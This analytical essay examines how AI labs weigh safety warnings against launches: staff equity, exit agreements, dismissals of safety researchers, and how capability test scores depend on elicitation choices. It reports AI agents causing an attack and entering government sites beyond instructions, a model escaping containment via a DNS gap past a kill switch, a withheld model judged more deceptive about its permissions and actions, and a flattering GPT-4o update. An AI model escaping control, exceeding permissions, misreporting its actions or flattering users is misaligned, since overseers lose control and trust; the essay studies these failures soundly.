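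That estimate is for a system that OpenAI expanded after the attack. During the investigation, its researchers also tuned the monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour they knew had occurred, so testing them on the same events probably overstates how well they work. The published accounts describe the employees' request only in general terms, as a concern about monitoring during testing. The monitoring they wanted may have been weaker than the current system, or may not have covered ExploitGym.

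Somebody would also have had to act on the alert. The June 27 alert reached a person, who let the run continue. Suppose, using invented figures, that the monitors had a 90% chance of flagging the agents and the on-call staff then had a 50% chance of stopping the run. Together they would have prevented the attack 45% of the time. Monitoring therefore needs a rule for how staff respond to alerts. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive an alert of the highest severity should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

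The link to a launch date is also weaker than the headline suggests. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part and belonged to a family that customers could already use. The rush to release may still have mattered if it left the shared test systems unmonitored or their staff overworked, but nobody has shown that a launch deadline prompted the July tests.

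OpenAI gives another reason for the gap in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of its best models and its main training runs. The company may have made an honest mistake about where the danger lay, or it may have been under time pressure and unable to monitor everything, or both.

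OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A test that takes ten days would take twelve if the team got no extra computers. If those two days cost $10 million and a serious escape would cost $500 million, monitoring would have to cut the chance of an escape by more than 2 percentage points to be worth the delay. The finance department can estimate the cost of the delay, but two worried employees are unlikely to be able to prove that monitoring would reduce the risk by that much.

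### The flattering GPT-4o

A company can also set aside a warning because of a good test result, even when nobody mentions a deadline. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, a behaviour called sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

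*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's decision to launch a model update after some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company's automated tests, which it calls offline evaluations, had looked good. So had its A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of users on the old one. OpenAI chose to rely on these positive results over the testers' impression, and later called this the wrong decision.

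Some testers had commented on changes in tone and style, but none explicitly raised sycophancy in the hands-on checks, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. In the economists' terms, "feels slightly off" was cheap talk, while anyone in the meeting could check the user data. A manager who launches on good data can also defend the decision later more easily than one who delays a popular update because of a feeling.

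The more serious mistake was to treat the user data as if it answered the testers' concerns. People often like flattery, at least at first, so a flattering model can do well when users compare models. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It then judged whether the model was ready by the same kind of user approval it had partly trained the model on.

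Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural flaw, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of flawed updates and 15% of sound ones. Their unease about an update should raise the chance that it is flawed from 10% to about 31%. Suppose also that 80% of sound updates do well with users. If only 20% of flawed updates do well, a good result brings the chance of a flaw back down to 10%, and launching looks reasonable. But if the flaw is that the model flatters users, perhaps 80% of flawed updates do well too. A good result is then equally likely with or without the flaw, so the chance of a flaw stays at about 31%.

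It is easy to judge OpenAI too harshly here, because testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, and nobody writes a public account of those. A company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. Still, OpenAI could have held the update for a few days and asked the testers to find examples of what bothered them, so that other people could check at least some of their concerns.

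Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on checks and let some users try new versions early. These changes made testers' judgement of a finished model a formal part of the launch decision. The two employees who wrote about monitoring in 2026 reported a different kind of problem, which was that nobody would notice if a model behaved badly.

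### From six months to a few days

Disputes over testing time at OpenAI predate both cases. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety testing for the original GPT-4o into one week before its launch that May. One person told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. Another said, "We basically failed at the process". OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

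The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Some testers of o3, which was close to release, had less than a week, compared with six months for testers of GPT-4, which came out in 2023. OpenAI said that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

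A shorter test period can include as much testing as a longer one, because software can run tests overnight that once took a team several weeks. But automation helps most with questions that somebody has already written down. A person who had tested GPT-4, which was an unfamiliar kind of system at the time, told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

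As a rough illustration, suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a hidden danger, with the same chance of finding it each day. They have about a 95% chance of finding it within six months, but only an 11% chance within a week. To do as well in a week as in six months, they would have to work about 26 times as fast. Automated tools might achieve that for some dangers, but are less likely to for the kind that a curious person finds after spending weeks with the model.

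These accounts rely heavily on anonymous insiders, and neither newspaper could show that a longer test would have caught a specific problem. But the accounts do show that a fixed launch date can weaken a warning by limiting the time to gather evidence for it. If testing ends on Thursday and the launch is on Monday, a tester who finds something strange on Wednesday has one day to investigate it.

### When a signal did stop work

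OpenAI has also stopped work on a large scale because of safety signals. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Members of its technical staff told the Black Hat security conference in August that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

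On September 20, in a second escape, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) also reported that the kill switch failed. OpenAI responded with a broader halt, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

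In both late May and September, a model under development reached the internet when it was not supposed to. A team saw it happen in May and work continued, whereas the September incident led OpenAI to pause its most advanced work for eleven days. The change in response had several possible causes, because by September the company had better monitoring, stricter rules and more capable models, and there had been a public attack. But the comparison suggests that the May incident was serious enough to justify a pause by the standards OpenAI adopted a few months later.

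On September 28, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes them as tests of whether the model stayed within its permissions and reported its own actions accurately.

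This is the clearest case here of a safety finding overriding a launch date. OpenAI acted without waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra to harm anyone. It had promised after the GPT-4o episode to treat this kind of behavioural problem as a possible reason to block a launch. But the people who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra had an advantage over the GPT-4o testers and the two employees with the emails, because they could point to two scores that were worse than the previous model's. The decision shows that a measured concern can stop a launch at OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence about how the company would treat a concern that had not been measured.

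### Did it take a public incident?

The order of events suggests that the disclosure on July 21 made OpenAI more willing to halt work. Before then, the emails, the late-May observation and the June 27 alert did not stop the tests. The company interrupted its cyber evaluations for about two days in early July, but only after the agents had crashed a service that its researchers needed. Within ten weeks after the disclosure, it held back training runs, tests and a finished model.

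Safety concerns have delayed at least one earlier launch. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's first open-weight model in years, which anyone would be able to download and run, because it needed more safety tests. It came out a few weeks later. No disaster had forced the delay, but the case was unusual because OpenAI would not be able to recall the model once people had downloaded it. OpenAI may also have delayed other launches without announcing it, and its former employees have more reason to tell reporters about warnings it ignored than about ones it acted on. The public record probably makes the company look more reckless before July than it was.

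The models also changed over the same months. OpenAI slowed down in August partly because Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and its framework would have required a response to that even without the attack. So the attack cannot explain the whole change, but it may explain why OpenAI's response went beyond a single model and extended monitoring to evaluations it had previously left out.

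Outside pressure changed as well. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena about the attack, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported the GPT-6.1 Astra decision alongside a wider push within the industry to slow down until safety measures caught up. KFBK News Radio's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), a report on a critical essay by departing employee David Robinson, connected the delay with agents that had exceeded their instructions and entered US government websites without permission. On the day it confirmed the delay, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it.

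All this gave executives more reason to delay a release. In the spring, slowing the tests would have lost them time to competitors with no visible benefit. In late September, releasing a model with worse scores than its predecessor risked another incident while regulators were already asking questions, and holding it back gave the company evidence of caution. The people who decided on GPT-6.1 Astra may have cared only about safety, but for once the safe choice was also in the company's interest.

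## What does it cost an AI employee to raise or record a concern?

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have served OpenAI's interests, but the people who raise concerns have their own interests. Frontier developers pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights to part of the company's value. An employee who raises a concern can lose money if the resulting delay lowers that value, and much more if she loses her job for raising it.

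### How equity ties pay to launches

A company usually promises a new employee shares that vest, or become hers, in instalments, often over four years. Many companies make her wait several months or a year for the first instalment. If she resigns or the company dismisses her, she normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest.

Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private. Employees generally have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets investors buy some of the employees' shares and decides who can take part. After a stock-market listing, such as Anthropic's in autumn 2026, employees can sell to anyone, usually after waiting some months. In both cases, product launches can affect how much employees get for their shares, because investors pay more for a company whose products are selling.

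Suppose the invented tester received $2 million in shares when she joined her company two years ago, vesting evenly over four years, and the share price has not changed since. Half of the shares have vested. If a one-month delay lowers the company's value by 1%, she loses $20,000. If the company dismisses her, she loses the $1 million that has not vested. A 2% chance of dismissal therefore costs her $20,000 on average, the same as the delay. Her lead, with $20 million in shares, would lose $200,000 from the same delay.

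Most testers, then, probably feel more pressure from the fear of losing their jobs than from the share price. That fear should be weaker in testers who could quickly get a job on similar terms at a competitor.

Equity can also encourage people to speak up, because a disaster would lower the share price. Suppose launching on time carries a 1% chance of an accident that would halve the company's value. The tester's expected loss from launching on time is $10,000, less than the $20,000 she would lose from a delay. At a 3% chance, her expected loss is $30,000, so the delay would cost her less. Her expected loss reflects harm to people outside the company only if courts, regulators or customers make the company pay for it.

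### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose vested equity. Company documents that Vox obtained also allowed OpenAI to exclude former employees from tender offers, which could leave them with no way to sell their equity.

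OpenAI's terms for departing employees went well beyond ordinary vesting. People who leave a company normally have nothing more to lose from it, so they can be valuable witnesses, but these terms gave them something to lose for the rest of their lives. The agreement was also secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was quiet because she was satisfied or because she had signed it.

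Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign. He expected to lose equity that he estimated made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and Altman's signature, although a chief executive may sign many documents without studying each clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

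OpenAI's threat to take back vested equity could have deterred former employees from criticizing the company even if, as Altman said, OpenAI never carried it out. A former employee with $2 million in vested equity who saw even a 5% chance of losing it over one critical post would have faced an expected loss of $100,000.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind among the signatories. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to tolerate open criticism from their staff, and to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. If all of that failed, they wanted companies not to punish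 people who made confidential information about risks public.

The letter contained few specifics, which Platformer found frustrating. In the accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo made one concrete complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. The signatories may have had little to reveal, or their agreements may have stopped them from revealing more. OpenAI's reversal in May did not settle which explanation was right, because people could then publish the opinion that the company was reckless fairly safely, but they still had to keep confidential information, such as test results, secret.

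OpenAI answered that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its record on safety. It had also set up an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns.

### Leaving before the shares vest

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026 and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, not that it was fake. He also argued that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

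Coxon left Anthropic before any of his equity vested. He told the Axios reporter Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had worked there for four months and that employees had to stay six months for their equity to vest. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean he stayed about two months.

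Giving up the shares makes Coxon easier to believe, because he no longer gained from a higher valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too, against his financial interest. The sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and his resignation does not prove that the company was suppressing warnings. He was worried about what would come next, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in oversight.

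Unusually, some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, says that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. According to paddo, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

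Amodei and Coxon disagreed mainly about the remedy. Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary. Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), but his plan for slowing down did not involve halting training.

This suggests that an Anthropic employee can say AI may kill everyone and stay in good standing. But Anthropic's leaders say much the same in public, and sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about the danger partly to make their products sound powerful. Agreeing with Coxon about the next ten years also doesn't delay a release, whereas a tester who announces that next Thursday's model is unsafe contradicts a plan her colleagues are working on. The replies to Coxon are therefore little evidence of how colleagues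 would treat that tester.

They do illustrate how one person can make it easier for others to speak. paddo borrows the term "preference cascade" for this, meaning that people voice a private opinion once they see that others share it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of such cascades in 1978. Applied to ten employees with the same worry, it might work like this: the first speaks up unprompted, the second speaks if one person already has, the third if two have, and so on, until all ten have spoken. If the first person becomes slightly more cautious and waits for someone else to begin, nobody speaks, although the other nine have not changed their minds.

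### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Three weeks after Coxon resigned, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety team. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, 2026. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said its investigation had confirmed that the three violated its rules on handling sensitive information, "breaking the trust essential to our work".

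The Journal's sources alleged more specifically that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. Two of them had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was auditing at OpenAI's request. But OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or the attack when it answered questions from Forlini (2026) for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

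On October 8 the three replied in an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and each also posted a separate explanation.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | The researcher's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the investigation | OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager who co-led work on safety cases | OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked |
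| Mikita Balesni | Tests for misaligned behaviour, and talks with other companies about keeping models easy to monitor | The three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. He had removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor. They write that the article damaged their work. OpenAI rejected their version of events, saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, carried by ABC News as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

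OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared, who received it or which rule they broke. It is also unclear whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs, which would be some of the best evidence on whether the company applied its rules fairly. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while the work was going on. If so, Korbak could have followed the rules as he understood them and still done something his managers considered a serious breach.

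All three worked on safety, but this does not settle the matter. A company that wanted to discourage criticism might dismiss safety researchers. However, these researchers also handle unusually sensitive material and talk to outsiders as part of their jobs, so they have more chances than most employees to break a confidentiality rule. Leaking some of that material would be dangerous. For example, a report on how models escaped a sandbox could help someone repeat the escape.

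Wang's case is the easiest to compare with a just culture. By her account, the executive's messages were mixed in with her own, she opened a sensitive one by accident, and she told the executive within minutes. If OpenAI dismissed her only for that, it punished an honest mistake that she had reported herself, and her former colleagues may keep quiet about theirs. But OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct among the three, which would have to involve more than one accidental click.

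The three write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, and no published survey of OpenAI's staff confirms it. But even a justified dismissal can frighten people if they cannot tell what it was for. Suppose a tester would lose $1 million in unvested shares if she were fired, and she believes that emailing an outside auditor carries a 0.5% risk of that. The expected cost of the email is $5,000. If an unexplained dismissal raises her estimate of the risk to 3%, the expected cost rises to $30,000.

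OpenAI could lower that figure without disclosing anything about the three. Korbak and colleagues ask the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A written list of what staff can share, and whom to ask when they are unsure, would protect employees who follow it and make later dismissals easier to defend.

### Why a written finding can be a liability

Company lawyers also worry about what employees write, because it can become evidence against the company. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial (discovery). If an engineer warns of a danger in a memo and an accident follows, the memo can help the injured person's lawyers prove that the company knew. In some cases, proof that the company knew and carried on anyway also exposes it to punitive damages, which it pays on top of compensation.

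Suppose an accident has a 2% chance of happening and would cost the company $500 million, and a memo about the danger would add $50 million to the damages. If nobody writes the memo, the expected cost is $10 million. If someone writes it and nobody acts, the expected cost rises to $11 million. But if the memo leads to a repair that halves the chance of an accident, the expected cost falls to $5.5 million, plus the price of the repair.

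A lawyer who reviews the memo may disagree, because she is responsible for the extra $50 million, while an engineer is responsible for the chance of an accident. Advice to write less can therefore make sense for her but be bad for the company. Writing less also protects the company less than it seems to, because a court may decide that the company should have known about a danger even if no memo exists. A company that destroys documents once it expects a lawsuit can face separate penalties.

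Companies can send sensitive findings through their lawyers. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts. The privilege may encourage people to be frank, but sending a finding through lawyers can also keep it from the engineers who could fix the problem.

Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research like theirs on young people's safety in its virtual-reality products. Sattizahn said a teenager in Germany had told researchers that strangers in virtual reality had made sexual advances to his brother, who was under ten. According to Sattizahn, a superior then ordered the team to delete the recording and written notes of the teenager's account.

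Meta denied suppressing research and said its critics had selected documents to fit a false story. It said it had approved almost 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. It also said privacy law requires companies to delete information they collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

The number of studies shows that Meta allowed a good deal of research, but it doesn't show what its lawyers removed. The privacy rule may well explain why a particular recording had to be deleted, but it would still have allowed Meta to keep an anonymous note that a young child had reportedly received sexual advances, which is the information a safety team needs. Outsiders would have to compare the drafts with the final reports to find out how much the lawyers' changes affected the findings.

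A company can also discourage unwelcome research without involving lawyers. In December 2025, WIRED reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left amid concerns that the company was becoming reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team felt a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff afterwards that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. OpenAI said it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research.

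WIRED's account relies largely on people close to the team and does not identify any published finding that OpenAI falsified. The case also concerns job losses rather than dangerous capabilities. But it suggests that a researcher can tell the truth in every paper and still leave readers with too favorable an impression if the company is more willing to publish some results than others.

### Can scarce researchers afford to dissent?

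Curi (2026) argues in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that a small group of elite AI scientists are so hard to replace that their employers may fear them more than they fear their employers. Competition for them drove the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. They criticise company strategy openly on X, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety to keep them.

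Employees can point to some victories. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticised. Staff also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. More than 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a petition for slower development, according to Korbak and colleagues.

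It is hard to know how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. Executives were also responding to public anger about AI and a series of safety incidents, and might have changed course without the researchers' influence.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to quit unless he came back, and he returned within five days. Platformer notes that many stood to make millions from their equity if the company stayed on its commercial path. They may also have liked Altman or distrusted the board. Still, the episode shows that employees can use their collective power to protect a company's growth as easily as to slow it down.

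By late 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their influence would be enough. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some people thought training should stop entirely. Researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees said their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

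Both companies disputed the implication. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to improve security.

The two Axios reports conflict less than they seem to. The successes that Curi lists are mostly about political donations, legislation and public positions, where an executive can give way without losing a product. Withholding a finished model is a much bigger sacrifice. The people in the November report had also been able to raise their concerns, since the companies were debating them internally, but they were afraid of being overruled. Nearly all of them stayed anonymous, however, so they probably saw some risk in being identified, whether from their managers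 or from their confidentiality agreements.

Scarce expertise may also protect pretraining researchers more than safety researchers. Losing a leading pretraining researcher may delay the next model or make it worse, which hurts the company immediately, while losing a safety researcher may let the next model ship sooner. Korbak and Balesni were established specialists and lead authors on a well-known paper about monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI may have had good cause to dismiss them, but their expertise did not prevent it.

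Junior employees have even less protection. They have less money saved and fewer contacts at other companies, and most of their shares have not vested. Some people told Milliken and colleagues that they had stayed silent because they were inexperienced or held a junior position. Some junior employees also depend on their employer for the right to live in the country. A foreign worker on an American H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave.

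Coxon was 27 and had been at Anthropic for a few months, but he had worked on pretraining at two leading developers and still had his OpenAI equity. A 27-year-old who checks test results would take a bigger risk by doing the same.

Contractors usually have no equity to lose, which removes one reason to keep quiet, but their jobs are often much less secure. In September 2025 WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, which supplied workers to rate the answers of Google's AI products, had laid off more than 200 of them during a dispute over pay and working conditions. Some workers alleged retaliation, and Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed them. A rater who notices a model giving dangerous answers would also be working for a supplier that wants to keep its client, and might never meet anyone who can delay a launch.

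## What changes when a test result decides whether a model can be released?

The employees in these disputes had to persuade someone to act on a concern. A capability threshold should make persuasion unnecessary, because the company has promised in advance how it will respond if a model reaches it. But the promise also gives the company a financial reason to prefer a low test result, and the company also designs the test, runs it and interprets the score.

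Suppose two more weeks of testing would cost $1 million and raise the chance of finding that a model is over the threshold from 20% to 50%. If that finding leads to safeguards and delays worth $100 million, the extra testing has an expected cost of $31 million. A company with no threshold would pay only $1 million for the same testing and might learn something useful. The model is equally dangerous in both companies, and outsiders would suffer much of the harm if it were released without the safeguards.

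### One model, several scores

Suppose a model is over a test's threshold if it solves at least half of the tasks. The model has a 0.2 chance of solving each task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If the testers allow n attempts per task and count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Attempts per task | Expected score | Compared with the 50% mark |
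|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Below |
| 2 | 36% | Below |
| 3 | 49% | Below |
| 4 | 59% | Above |
| 10 | 89% | Above |

A company can accurately report the same model as under the threshold by allowing three attempts or over it by allowing four. Better elicitation also raises the score. If improved tools increase the chance of success per attempt from 20% to 30%, the score with three attempts rises from 49% to 66%.

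The number of attempts a test should allow depends on how someone would misuse the model. A hacker can retry a failed exploit immediately, so ten attempts may be too few. Someone following a laboratory procedure that takes a month cannot easily test ten versions of it, so the score for a single attempt may better reflect the real danger.

The jump from 20% to 89% also depends on every task being equally hard for the model. If the model instead has a 40% chance of solving each task in half of the set and no chance of solving the others, it still scores 20% with one attempt but only 49.7% with ten, just under the threshold. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, it scores 20% however many attempts it gets. Testers cannot tell these models apart without running the extra attempts.

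AI companies have sometimes tested with too little effort. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy history that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason step by step). It judged the risk of seriously underestimating the models' abilities to be low, and had disclosed the gaps in its internal report. One round of tests finished three days late because staff were improving how they drew out the models' abilities. Anthropic then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

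The October 2024 revision also removed some specific rules, such as using 1% of computing power for elicitation. Anthropic replaced them with a general requirement to match the effort that likely adversaries would make, because particular methods go out of date. The new requirement describes the goal better, but an auditor could check the 1% figure much more easily.

OpenAI also bases its testing standard on what an attacker could do. Its testers should use the model's most capable settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. But its evaluation rules don't specify a number of attempts, so a team can follow them and still choose whether to report 49% or 59%.

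### From a score to a verdict

Companies also choose the tasks. OpenAI first runs automated tests, for which it sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, and then slower investigations that may involve outside experts or laboratory work. If the automated scores stay below the thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. The automated tests can therefore determine whether the slower investigations happen, and OpenAI may never investigate a danger those tests don't cover.

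The pass mark is often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' rules, scored every company below 25% on how well it defined the amount of risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

More precise definitions can be hard to settle. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July 2026. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if AI progress stays at a constant pace, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has been difficult to define. That is a plausible reason, but changing the threshold also changes when Anthropic must commission an external review. The company has to do so if a Risk Report covers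 a model over the threshold and the public version omits important information.

A company needs a rule for handling uncertainty when a result falls near the pass mark. Suppose the test has 40 tasks and the company uses the conventional 5% standard of statistical significance. If it assumes the model is safe until the test shows otherwise, solving 26 or more tasks triggers safeguards, but if it assumes the model is dangerous, solving 15 or more does. For scores from 15 to 25, the outcome therefore depends on which assumption the company starts with.

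Repeated testing makes it easier for a company to get the result it wants without falsifying any numbers. Suppose a model can be released only if it solves fewer than half the tasks on a test. A model that solves 55% of such tasks in the long run would still score below half on about 21% of 40-task tests. If the company ran three different versions of the test and reported only the lowest score, it would have about a 51% chance of reporting a score below half.

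One way to reduce this temptation is to require much of the same safety work whatever the result, so that a company gains less from a low score. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

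Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the level it considers dangerous, to warn that a model might reach that level before the next round of tests. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the dangerous level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Because the first bad result did not block the launch, staff had less reason to dispute it.

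### Who signs off, and what rivals can change

The comparison scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so closing much of the gap did not require new science. In many cases it was unclear who made the final decision or could veto it, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

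OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which the chief executive can overrule, has instructions to keep its advice "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Although it is reasonable to avoid pointless delays, this means that the group has to explain why a milder measure would not be enough whenever it recommends a long halt. No similar instruction requires the people who want to launch to consider a longer delay.

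Anthropic requires more approval for changing its policy than for most decisions under it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a new threshold, but the board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two executives can usually decide alone that a model is below the existing threshold. If they found a threshold inconvenient, they could more easily interpret the evidence generously than change the rule. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal councils review the plan for responding to an alert.

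All three companies also take rivals into account in their rules. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

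These conditions prevent a company from simply copying its least careful rival, but they still allow standards to fall. Suppose every developer blocks 95% of dangerous requests, and then one starts blocking only 60%. Under a rule like OpenAI's, each of the others could drop to 61% if it judged that the harm was already available elsewhere. The comparison of frameworks warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

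Anthropic's rules for competition can require it to slow down in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it must match or exceed their overall level of protection, even if that means delaying. In other situations it doesn't have to pause, but says it would strongly consider it.

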